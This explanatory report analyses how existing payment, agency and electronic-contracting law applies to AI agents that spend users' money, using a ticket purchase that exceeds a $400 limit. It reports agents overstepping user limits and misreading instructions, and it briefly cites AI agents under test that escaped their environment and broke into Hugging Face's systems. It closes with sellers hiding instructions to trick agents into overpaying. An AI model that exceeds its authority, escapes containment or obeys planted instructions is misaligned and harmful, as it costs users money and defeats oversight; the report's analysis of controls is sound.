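# How Existing Financial Law Applies to AI Agents That Hold and Move Money

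## How AI agents come to hold and move money

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks without a person approving each step. Some AI agents now shop, pay for online services, move money between accounts and place trades. Legislators wrote most of the financial laws that govern these activities before such software existed, with people and companies in mind. Courts, regulators and banks now have to work out what those laws require when a program gives the payment order.

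Almost every case involves two parties, the user and the provider. The user is the person or business that gives the AI agent its instructions and whose money is at stake. The provider is the company that supplies the AI agent. Lawyers also use "agent" in a much older sense, for a person or company that acts for someone else, the principal, and can bind the principal to a contract. This report calls such a person or company a "legal agent" to distinguish it from the software. Whether an AI agent can also be a legal agent is disputed.

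### What counts as a transacting AI agent

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on AI agents in commerce, sets four conditions. The software has lasting access to assets or a means of payment, plans and executes transactions itself, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as payment networks or exchanges.

A chatbot that only gives advice does not meet these conditions, because it may recommend a savings account but the user still has to move the money. A conventional trading program executes transactions, but it follows rules that someone set in advance, such as selling a share whenever its price falls by five percent. An AI agent receives a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps, so the person who set the goal often cannot predict which seller it will choose or what it will pay.

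Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, defines an agent somewhat differently, by its power to start or shape a transaction on someone's behalf. On this test, a simple script that controls a wallet can qualify, while a very capable customer-service bot that cannot create any obligation does not. The test fits payment law rather well, since a payment changes who owns what regardless of how the software arrived at it. But AI agents are harder to govern than scripts because nobody wrote down the rule that produced the payment, and the test does not account for this difference.

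Products differ in how much approval they leave to the user. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, Munday's post on the Bank of England's staff blog, repeats a four-step scale from the card network Visa. At the first step, the software only recommends products. At the second, it makes payments that the user verifies. At the third, it pays under rules the user set beforehand, and at the fourth, it runs whole sequences of payments with other AI agents. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature that launched in the United States on November 13, 2026, belongs on the second step because it requires a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Mao and colleagues would call such a product a "co-pilot" and exclude it. It still matters for financial law because the AI agent finds the seller and assembles the order, and the user's approval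 may later serve as evidence of consent.

The harder legal problems begin at the third step. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy two concert tickets for at most $400. The AI agent finds the concert sold out and buys two seats on a resale site for $1,900. The tickets are genuine, the seller knew nothing of the limit, and nobody stole a card or a password. The user wanted tickets and gave the AI agent the means to pay, but never agreed to the extra $1,500. An unauthorized payment is one that the account holder did not consent to within the meaning of the statute. The bank or card issuer usually bears most of the loss from such payments, so who bears the loss here depends largely on whether this payment was unauthorized.

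At launch, ChatGPT Wallet would have shown the user the $1,900 total and let them refuse it. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects people eventually to delegate purchases within set limits on spending, category or time. What happens in the example could then happen to ordinary cardholders.

### Five ways to give an AI agent access to money

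The most familiar arrangement is a stored card. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes how this works in ChatGPT Wallet. The user adds a card once. The AI agent prepares an order, and the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network supplies a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiration date, so neither the AI agent nor the merchant receives the real card details. As in an ordinary card payment, the merchant then sends the token to its own bank (the acquirer), which passes the request through the network to the bank that gave the user the card (the issuer). The issuer approves or declines the payment.

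A debit card issuer holds the user's money, while a credit card issuer lends the user money for the purchase and bills them later. The provider can withhold the order, the merchant can cancel it, and the network or the issuer can refuse it. The user can still dispute the purchase afterward. Mastercard argues that its Agent Pay program helps issuers, acquirers and merchants apply controls because it shows them that an AI agent is making the purchase. They don't get that signal when an agent types a saved card number into a checkout page.

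An AI agent with access to a user's bank account can pay without using a card network. In Europe and Britain, this access usually takes the legal form of a payment initiation service, in which a licensed firm places a payment order from the user's account at another institution without holding the funds. The user chooses a bank and proves their identity to it with two independent factors, such as a password and a phone (the rules call this strong customer authentication). The firm transmits the order, and the bank debits the account and sends the money to the seller's bank. In the United States, the user more often links the account through a data company, and a payment firm then pulls the money through the Automated Clearing House, the network that banks use for batches of transfers. A cruder method is for the user to hand over their online banking password so that the agent can log in as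 them.

The user's bank holds the money throughout and can refuse or delay an order, and the user can cut off the connection. But once an instant transfer has gone through, the bank can generally do little more than ask the recipient's bank to return the money. Bank transfers also mostly lack the card networks' procedure for disputes with merchants.

A provider can also hold the money itself. The user pays money to the provider, which records the amount on its own ledger and keeps the cash in an account at a partner bank, often pooled with other users' money. When the AI agent buys something, the provider reduces the user's balance and pays the seller. A purchase larger than the balance would fail, which limits the user's possible losses unless the user has switched on automatic top-ups. The provider is also the main party able to stop a payment, since the partner bank may see only one large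 account. If the provider fails, the user's chance of recovering the money depends on the provider's records and on any rules that kept customers' money separate from its own.

With a self-custodied wallet, the user or the AI agent holds the secret keys instead of a company, and whoever has the keys can move the money. The money is usually a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer aims to keep its value fixed against a currency such as the dollar. It moves on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Mao and colleagues describe a typical payment under x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase initiated. The AI agent asks a web server for data, and the server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and machine-readable payment instructions. The agent then pays, repeats the request and receives the data. Engineers reserved that code for online payments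 in 1997, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, but fixed card fees made small payments uneconomic.

With a blockchain wallet, no bank stands between payer and payee. The user can build a spending limit into the wallet's software, and some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a given address, but nobody can ordinarily reverse a completed transfer. Gong expects AI agents to try this arrangement before the others because a conventional account requires identity checks and screening for money laundering, while software can control a blockchain address without either. Gong adds that this does not make blockchain payments safer.

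The last arrangement is a brokerage account. The user opens it in their own name and creates a key that lets software submit orders, ideally one that permits trading but not withdrawals. When the AI agent sends an order, the broker checks it against the account's funds and limits, then routes it to an exchange or a trading firm. A clearing house arranges the transfer of cash and securities between the two sides, usually a day or two later. The broker or its custodian holds the assets. The user can revoke the key, and the broker can reject an order or cancel one that hasn't been executed, but a completed trade normally binds both sides. If an AI agent with instructions to invest $400 buys $1,900 of shares, the user can sell the excess, but only at the market price at the time of the sale.

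In all five arrangements, the $400 limit may exist only in the user's instructions to the AI agent. An issuer or a bank can stop the $1,900 payment but has no particular reason to, because the order looks valid. Protocols such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol are meant to reduce this problem by giving other companies in the chain better evidence about the AI agent and its authority.

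### Statutes, licenses and the regulatory perimeter

In financial law, a legislature passes a statute that defines an activity and creates rights and duties around it, and a government agency then fills in the details by regulation. In the United States, for example, Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, and a rule called Regulation E details how much of an unauthorized payment a consumer may have to bear.

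A company also needs a license to carry on some activities as a business. Depending on the activity, the company may then have to hold a minimum amount of capital, keep customers' money separate from its own, verify who its customers are, keep records or handle complaints in a set way. The line between activities that need a license and those that don't is called the regulatory perimeter. Carrying on an activity that needs a license without having one can be a crime.

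Whether a business needs a financial license depends mainly on its activities, such as taking deposits, sending money for others, giving investment advice or lending, and much less on its technology. Software cannot apply for a license, so what matters is whether a person or company carries on a licensed activity through the AI agent. The answer differs among the five arrangements. A provider that holds balances and pays sellers from them looks much like a money transmitter, the United States category for a business that receives money from one person to send to another. A provider that only passes a card token to a merchant may do nothing that needs a license. With a self-custodied wallet, there may be no company whose activities could require one.

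This matters for safety because many safety duties (legal duties to prevent, limit, stop, record or compensate for harmful actions by an AI agent) apply only to licensed businesses or to defined types of payment. Two providers could supply equally careless AI agents that cause the same $1,500 loss, yet owe their users quite different things because only one of them handled the money. Contract law and consumer law also bind businesses with no financial license. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that the British competition authority confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law covers decisions by AI systems.

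Munday writes that whoever deploys an AI agent remains legally responsible for its actions. Visa finds it unclear who should be responsible for a wrong purchase, and lists the user, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model and the merchant as candidates. The two positions are fairly close, since almost nobody proposes that the software should pay. "Whoever deploys it" could mean either the user or the provider in the ticket example, and one of them or someone else in the chain has to bear the $1,500 cost.

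### How much AI agents actually pay for

So far the sums are small. In December 2025 Visa announced that it and its partners had completed "hundreds" of purchases by AI agents. Hobart-Williams (2026) reports in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that by October 2026 Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners, but its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expected the business to remain "very small" over the following four quarters. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its financial year and did not disclose how many came from AI agents.

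Hobart-Williams also reports the closest figure to a market share, an estimate Mastercard cited in July 2026 that AI agents mediated 0.4 percent of online purchases worldwide by number and 0.2 percent by value. If the estimate is right, the average purchase mediated by an agent is about half the size of the average online purchase. "Mediated" may include sales that a person completed, so the share in which an agent made the payment could be lower.

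Payments on blockchains are easier to count because the ledgers are public. Visa and the data firm Artemis found that x402 had carried about $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments between May 2025 and April 21, 2026, excluding test and sham activity. A newer rival, the Machine Payments Protocol, had carried about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 payments during its first weeks. Visa's article puts the average payment on both at a fraction of a cent, but its totals work out to averages of about 14 cents and 22 cents. Most of these payments are for data and computing time that programs buy, rather than for consumer purchases such as concert tickets.

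The Payments Association polled 100 British online retailers, and 58 percent believed that AI agents had already bought from them, though more than half of that group only suspected it. Its report also found no meaningful volume in Britain on any of the new card programs or payment protocols. Both findings could be true, since an AI agent that fills in an ordinary checkout form is hard to tell from a person, but the retailers may also be guessing.

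Consumers are far more willing to use AI to choose products than to let it pay. In a May survey of 2,065 American adults commissioned by Visa (2026), 72 percent had used an AI assistant, but only 23 percent of those asked about payments trusted generative AI to handle them. PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) surveyed 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, of whom about 35 percent would let an AI agent use their saved payment details and 6 percent would give it full autonomy. Visa paid for both surveys and has an interest in finding that people want a trusted payment brand. However, *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reports similar caution in a Bank of America survey, in which 72 percent of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping at all.

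They have some reason for caution. In the autumn of 2026, Visa had 22 AI agents make 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57 percent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many of the agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted, roughly as in the ticket example.

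Central banks have so far measured the use of AI in finance more broadly. In a 2024 survey that Gong cites, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's main conduct regulator for finance, found that 75 percent of the financial firms they surveyed used AI and that 55 percent of the uses involved some automated decision-making. Few of those uses were fully autonomous, and the survey did not measure payments by AI agents.

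The forecasts are far larger. The Payments Association quotes estimates from two consulting firms. McKinsey estimates that AI agents could influence $3 trillion to $5 trillion of retail revenue worldwide by 2030, and Bain projects that they could account for 15 to 25 percent of online sales in the United States. Hobart-Williams notes that other analysts predict a tiny fraction of McKinsey's figure. Part of the gap probably comes from what each forecaster counts, since revenue that AI "influences" can include a sale in which a person reads a recommendation and then pays in the usual way.

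## Four views of how existing law applies

Almost everyone who has written on the subject accepts that the law applies to AI agents. They disagree about how well statutes written for people and companies handle a case like the $1,900 ticket purchase, and what legislators should change. Some consumer advocates and regulators think existing law is enough. Many payment lawyers accept that it applies but want to adapt its payment rules. A think tank and several industry bodies complain that rules written for humans hold back useful AI agents, while a few lawyers and at least one American senator want a separate register or statute for AI agents. These views overlap, and the British banking association shares parts of three of them.

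### Existing law already covers AI agents

Financial statutes place duties on people and firms according to what they do. A bank that replaces a clerk with software is still a bank, and its customers keep their rights. On this view, it hardly matters that the statute doesn't mention AI, because it covered the clerk's work without mentioning clerks.

The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an American nonprofit that represents low-income consumers, told the House Financial Services Committee in August 2026 that federal consumer law is "agnostic to underlying technologies" and that a company that harms a customer through AI is as liable as one that does so by other means. Its clearest example is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires a lender that refuses a credit application to give specific reasons. A lender that cannot give them because its model is too complex to explain therefore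 breaks the statute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer finance, said the same in 2022. It later withdrew that guidance along with many other documents, but the withdrawal did not change the statute.

The Center also opposes safe harbors, which would exempt companies from liability if they followed approved practices. Companies, not consumers, control the AI systems, so an exemption would shift losses from mistakes onto the people least able to prevent them. And since nearly every financial product will soon use AI in some form, an exemption for AI would eventually cover the whole industry.

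Old laws can be read broadly. If a bank's fraud software wrongly freezes an account and the customer's transfer fails, the Center would treat the failure as an "error" under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, reasoning that the bank made an incorrect transfer of zero dollars. The bank would then have to investigate within the Act's deadlines. But the Center acknowledges that banks seem to believe the Act doesn't apply. Until a court or regulator adopts the Center's interpretation, this right is of limited use to the customer.

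British regulators take a similar view. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) sets out the shared position of the competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications regulators. They agree that AI agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes", and that a system's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organization using it. A shopping assistant could be subject to data protection, financial, online safety and consumer law at the same time. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their customers, already applies to firms that use AI agents. The data protection regulator requires traceable logs and meaningful human involvement.

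The Forum says its paper is a contribution to debate, not policy, so a firm could hardly rely on it in a dispute. It also concedes that responsibility is harder to establish when several AI agents interact and one error sets off others. If an AI agent compares offers, accepts the terms and pays almost at once, the user may struggle to follow what happened. The Forum suggests clear thresholds above which an AI agent must ask for human approval, which would have helped with the tickets.

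The National Consumer Law Center does not know how courts will treat an AI agent that the consumer, rather than the bank, has chosen to use. It leaves open whether the law will recognize the software as the consumer's legal agent, with duties of loyalty; who is liable when it spends more than the consumer intended; and whether a disclosure counts if only the AI agent read it. But the Center insists that consumers must at least keep their existing rights to dispute errors and unauthorized use.

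That is a large concession, because the Center's confident statements mostly concern companies that use AI on their customers. In the ticket example, the customer brought the AI agent, and the card issuer may have used no AI. The rule that a bank is responsible for its own tools doesn't determine who pays for a mistake by the customer's tool. The case for existing law is therefore strongest where a licensed firm runs the AI agent, and much weaker where an outside provider supplies it.

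### The law applies, but payment rules need adapting

The drafters of payment law mostly pictured a person authorizing each payment at or near the time of paying. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, concluded in a January 2026 white paper that existing consumer rules have an "uncertain application" to payments by AI agents.

The association's argument for change is fairly conservative. When Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, electronic payments were about as new as payments by AI agents are today. The Act limited what consumers could lose to unauthorized transactions, which gave them the confidence to move much of their spending to electronic payments. The association wants the same to happen with payments by AI agents. Its president, Lindsey Johnson, said in a press release that protections should evolve alongside technology, "not years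 after problems emerge". Banks also have a direct interest in the outcome, since they bear most of the cost of unauthorized payments.

In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards. The law firm Baird Holm explains that both rely on the customer authorizing a transaction in real time. But both also allow for payments that the customer authorized in advance, and for payments by another person whom the customer has allowed to use the account. A payment by an AI agent with a standing instruction somewhat resembles both kinds. Baird Holm finds "a mass of unanswered questions" about purchases that exceed the user's limits, particularly when the merchant could not have known those limits.

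Payment lawyers disagree about how uncertain the law is. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a firm that advises banks, warned in January that banks may unwittingly take on the job of covering losses from AI agents' mistakes, because Regulation E can make them liable for both unauthorized and incorrect transfers. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), written in June, is far more confident and describes the law on disputes between users and their banks as "largely settled". In Goodwin's view, a user who gives their credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows, even if the third party goes beyond what the user intended. The exceptions are when the user had already told the bank that the permission was withdrawn, or when the bank broke its own security procedures.

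If the user in the ticket example had paid with a debit card, Goodwin's reading would make the user responsible for the whole $1,900, though the user could then try to recover the excess from the provider. Goodwin sees that dispute between user and provider as the real legal risk. Dickinson Bradshaw worries that the bank might have to refund the money instead.

There are two reasons to adapt the rules. One is that nobody can tell who bears the loss. The other is that the law is clear enough but harsh on users, who lose their protection by using a product in the ordinary way. Guidance from a regulator might resolve the uncertainty. But if Goodwin is right, guidance that only restated the law would make the problem more visible without solving it, and the rule itself would have to change.

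The British government and some central bankers also hold this view. The Treasury has consulted on payment rules, and Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has given a speech on the subject. UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), a response to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum on behalf of some 300 financial firms, gives an example of what is unclear. British payment firms must reimburse many customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending money, but they can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. UK Finance's members do not know whether leaving the payment to an AI agent affects the threshold for gross negligence. They also do not know who is responsible when an AI agent acting for a customer makes a decision that loses money.

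### Rules written for people hold AI agents back

Clemens makes the case for looser rules in *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank. According to the article, AI agents could soon watch thousands of listings at once and buy when the price is right, which would save consumers time and money and could help businesses match supply to demand more closely. Clemens argues that rules built around human decisions will slow this down. Companies that cannot predict their liability will build the uncertainty into their prices and products, and the longer they do so, the more entrenched their costly workarounds will become as industry standards.

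Some of the obstacles affect companies that buy from other companies. Procurement requirements in healthcare, food and finance assume that a human authorized each transaction. Public companies face a further problem because Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires executives to certify personally that they have designed and evaluated their company's internal controls. When an AI agent does the purchasing, those controls consist largely of its settings and logs. Clemens writes that the Securities and Exchange Commission has offered little guidance on whether these would satisfy the requirement.

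Clemens, however, wants more protection for consumer payments. Regulation E allows a consumer to authorize a payment by a "card, code, or other means", which presumably includes giving login details to an AI agent. A consumer whose AI agent ordered the wrong item, or paid a price any human would have recognized as a typo, might then have no right to dispute the payment. Clemens asks the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to make clear that consumers who authorize an AI agent don't waive all their rights to have errors corrected. The National Consumer Law Center asks Congress for much the same thing.

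Clemens probably overstates the danger in claiming that consumers would lose these rights wherever the mistake occurred. Dickinson Bradshaw points out that Regulation E covers incorrect transfers as well as unauthorized ones. A bank that debited $4,000 for a $400 purchase would presumably still have to correct its own error, whether a person or an AI agent had placed the order.

UK Finance comes closer to asking for looser rules in the usual sense. It wants regulators to make some payment rules more flexible and to consider whether the rules on financial advice can adapt to AI agents. It objects that the human oversight provisions in European AI law and in data protection law fit poorly with software whose purpose is to act without human input. It proposes supervision in proportion to risk, with firms checking outputs and outcomes instead of every step. But it warns regulators against issuing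 guidance too early, and it supports the Financial Conduct Authority's decision not to write special rules for AI.

Clemens concedes that most of the risks are familiar from other digital payments, that existing laws should largely apply, and that courts will work out the details. In support, Clemens quotes Jodie Kelley, chief executive of the Electronic Transactions Association, a payments industry body, who told a congressional committee in January 2026 that principles such as consent and liability still apply. UK Finance calls existing law a "strong foundation" and also concedes that current regulations do not explicitly stop innovation.

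The evidence that regulation is holding AI agents back is weak. Clemens names no product that a company delayed or withdrew because of these rules, and relies partly on Visa's prediction that 2025 would be the last year consumers shopped and paid alone. Consumers' distrust and the AI agents' poor results in Visa's shopping trials seem more likely explanations for slow adoption than Regulation E. If distrust is the main obstacle, the dispute rights that Clemens proposes might help the market more than any loosening of the rules.

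### AI agents need registration or a statute of their own

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious proposal. They argue that today's technical protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and that someone gave it technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it, what legal authority it had, or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They call this the "legal attribution gap" and expect it to widen as AI agents from different organizations deal with each other.

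Their remedy is a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. An independent registry would record each AI system and tie it to one or more identified people or companies. A machine-readable legal document, cryptographically attached to the AI agent, would set out what the agent may do, and could include the legislation and court decisions that apply to each act. Software would check the agent's conduct against that document as it acts, and what they call a legal kill switch could revoke the agent's authority.

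In the ticket example the document could contain the $400 limit, so the check should stop the $1,900 order before any money moves. If the check failed, the registry would at least show whom to pursue. But the check can only work if someone has turned the user's wishes into terms that software can test, which is easy for a dollar limit but not for an instruction to get "good seats".

Blycha and colleagues give existing law considerable credit. They argue that a company cannot escape liability by claiming that its AI agent was unpredictable, because published incidents have made that kind of harm foreseeable. They cite a 2024 Canadian decision rejecting Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They complain, however, that courts answer such questions slowly and after the event, and may struggle to trace the evidence to the responsible person. The National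 Consumer Law Center could accept all of this and still see no need for a registry, since slow enforcement and poor records are old problems in consumer law.

They also acknowledge limits, including participants who stay outside the framework and liability that would remain under the common law. Their open questions include a threat model, a basis in legislation and empirical validation. They still predict broad economic instability if states do not adopt such constraints fast enough. The design is untested, so it does not give enough support for that prediction.

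Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of a bill in June 2026 and introduced it on July 21 as S. 5051. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists him as the sole sponsor and shows that the Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it appears to remain. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

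A June draft bill from the Office of Senator Mark Warner would give users a right to send an AI agent to large online platforms in their place. The draft defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the preceding year, and the definition includes personal finance services. An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, before the agent could use a platform's special interface. Users who run an AI agent only for themselves would also have to register as providers.

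The draft also sets out duties that no contract could waive. An AI agent may not manage a user's financial accounts in a way that benefits itself at the user's expense, causes reasonably foreseeable harm, or departs from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records. The $1,900 purchase would almost certainly breach these duties.

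The user might still not recover the $1,500. The draft places the duties on the AI agent, which cannot pay a fine. The provider has to take reasonable measures to ensure compliance, and a "pattern or practice" of violations counts against the provider, but the consequences of a single bad purchase are unclear. The Commission would enforce the act and count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets fines. The draft gives users no right to sue for compensation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm that analyzed the bill as introduced, notes that the bill does not address when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide losses when an AI agent acts without authority.

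The bill is also not a financial statute. An analysis of the draft in Tech Policy Press describes it as a consumer protection measure for electronic commerce, and Warner planned a separate bill on financial markets, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Several financial agencies would still help the Commission write its regulations, and a working group would develop proposals on harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes by AI agents.

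Registration would also miss some AI agents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not cover an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user. In promoting the bill, Warner cited a July incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A consumer register would not have listed those agents, because they were not a consumer product. Still, the milder idea of a verifiable identity has support even among bodies that resist new rules. UK Finance's members favor "know your agent" checks, which would let a bank or merchant confirm what an AI agent is and whom it acts for.

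### Questions on which the views disagree

Much of the disagreement depends on whether software can be a legal agent. If it can, a user might argue that an AI agent exceeded its authority, much as an employer can with a human assistant. Neither the National Consumer Law Center nor Warner's bill settles the question. Blycha and colleagues would register the AI system as a legal object and hold the person or company behind it responsible.

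In the United States, the dispute over consent is whether a user who hands over a card or password has authorized every payment that follows or only payments within the user's limits. Goodwin argues the former for transfers from bank accounts. In Britain and the European Union, it is also unclear how the rules on strong customer authentication, which were designed for a person with a phone, apply to software that pays when that person is absent.

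Those who think existing law is sufficient also assume that a firm is responsible for each payment. The Consumer Duty binds financial firms, so their view depends heavily on which providers need a license and on what happens when an AI agent pays with stablecoins and no company is in control. Investing and lending have their own rules on advice, trading and credit, and a general-purpose AI agent may do a little of each without clearly falling under any of those rules.

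Other disagreements are partly about facts. Supporters of signed mandates (cryptographically signed records of what a user allowed) expect them to prove consent, while Blycha and colleagues doubt that a technical protocol can establish legal authority. The National Consumer Law Center points out that financial institutions have used algorithms for years without special exemptions. But regulators did write special rules for algorithmic trading, so both supporters and opponents of new rules can cite precedent. Asian regulators face the same questions under different statutes, and their choices offer some evidence of whether the American and European difficulties come from AI agents themselves or from the wording of particular laws.

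A provider's safety duties now depend largely on its legal category, and whether they should is still an open question. Warner's bill would apply the same duties of care and record-keeping whether or not the provider held the user's money, but it would not determine who has to repay the $1,500.

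## Whether software can be an agent in law

Software cannot be a legal agent under current American law. The user in the ticket example therefore cannot simply argue that the AI agent exceeded its authority. Whether the purchase binds the user depends on other rules. The company behind the software, however, may be a legal agent.

### What makes someone a legal agent

American courts usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. It is not a statute, but judges often follow it. Section 1.01, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person (the principal) shows that they want another person (the legal agent) to act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person agrees. The relationship is fiduciary,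 which means that the legal agent has to put the principal's interests ahead of its own.

Software fails this definition because it is not a person. The Restatement defines a person as an individual, an organization, a government body or any other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe obligations. An AI agent cannot own property, owe a debt or be sued. A comment in the Restatement classes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. Consent is also a problem. An AI agent may reply that it will take care of the tickets, but the reply creates no obligation because the software cannot owe one.

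Legislatures could give software legal capacity, as they have done for companies. Some scholars have proposed treating sophisticated programs as legal agents so that courts could apply the settled rules on authority, which protect both users and merchants. But those rules work partly because a human assistant who overspends can lose their job or have to repay the money. An AI agent has no job or money of its own to lose, so a user who sued it and won would recover nothing.

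A legal agent has actual authority to take an action when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to take that action. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* gives the example of an instruction to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each, which grants express authority. A standing request for the usual groceries also carries implied authority to make small choices.

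Apparent authority protects third parties. According to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, it exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. If a company quietly cuts its purchasing manager's budget, a supplier who has dealt with the manager for years can still hold the company to the next order, even if it exceeds the new budget.

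A principal can also ratify an unauthorized act by accepting it afterward, and the law then treats the act as authorized from the start. Ratification covers the whole transaction or none of it. A principal who learned the price and went to the concert anyway would probably have ratified the full $1,900.

Legal agents owe their principals duties of loyalty and care. They must act for the principal's benefit, stay within their instructions, and be as competent and diligent as agents in similar circumstances normally are.

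### Who owes the $1,500 under each theory

If the law treats the AI agent as a tool, the user bought the tickets. Contract law judges an agreement mainly by what each side communicated to the other. The resale site received an ordinary order for $1,900 and had no way to know about the $400 limit. The user therefore owes the full price unless the site knew, or should have known, that the order was a mistake. The user could try to recover the extra $1,500 from the provider under their contract, consumer law or negligence law, but the provider's terms may exclude much of its liability.

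The result changes if the provider is the user's legal agent, because it would then have had no actual authority to spend more than $400. As a company, the provider can be a legal agent if it agreed to act for the user and under the user's control. A clause in its terms of service denying this would not be decisive, because under the Restatement agency depends on the facts of the relationship, not on what the parties call it.

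The site could still claim that the provider had apparent authority, since the user allowed it to present their card. That argument is harder to make if the site thought it was dealing with the user in person, because it then had no belief about anyone's authority to act for them. It might argue instead that the user carelessly let it believe the order was theirs, a separate ground of liability that the Restatement calls estoppel. If the site succeeds on either argument, the user owes it $1,900 but can claim the extra $1,500 from the provider for ignoring instructions. If the site fails on both, it can generally pursue the provider, because someone who makes a contract for another person impliedly promises that they have authority to do so.

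The seller is therefore fairly safe on either theory, and the classification mostly affects whether the user or the provider bears the loss. Card and bank transfer statutes have their own tests of authority, so the user may be able to recover the money from a bank even when the contract with the seller stands.

### What the electronic contracting statutes add

American legislators dealt with contracts made by software long before AI agents existed. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 2 of the act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review.

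According to the official comment, an electronic agent is a tool and not a legal agent, despite the name. The drafters reasoned that people are responsible for the results of the tools they use, since a tool has no will of its own. They had in mind a bookseller's website and a carmaker's computer that reorders parts within preset limits. They also foresaw that AI might let programs "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

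Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* reproduces this provision almost unchanged. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments count the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. A user therefore can't escape the ticket purchase merely because no human saw the order. The statute leaves most other questions of attribution and mistake to ordinary state law, so the user can still argue that the order was not theirs for some other reason.

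Section 10, in the version in the Colorado Revised Statutes (*Effect of change or error*), lets an individual cancel a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must also give prompt notice, return what they received and not have benefited from it. The rule could cover a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page.

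In the ticket example, the AI agent made the error. The user could argue that if the AI agent's acts count as the user's own, its errors should too. The wording refers to an error by "the individual", which makes this argument difficult but not hopeless. It would probably fail anyway if the resale site displayed the $1,900 total before accepting the order, because the AI agent then had an opportunity to correct the mistake.

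Congress passed a similar federal statute, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Under the act, courts cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The user and the seller would be arguing about whether that condition is met, and the act has no test for deciding this.

The newest text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The General Assembly had recommended it to all states in December 2024, but it has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unlike the American statutes, it expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input.

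Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, unless the parties to the contract have agreed on another procedure. A surprising outcome alone does not prevent attribution. But under Article 8, which is optional for countries that adopt the law, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

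The ticket buyer would meet the first condition of Article 8 fairly easily, having set a $400 limit. The second is much harder to meet, because people do pay $1,900 for seats at sold-out concerts. But if the seller had hidden instructions on its page to trick AI agents into overpaying, it could hardly claim that it didn't expect the user to object.

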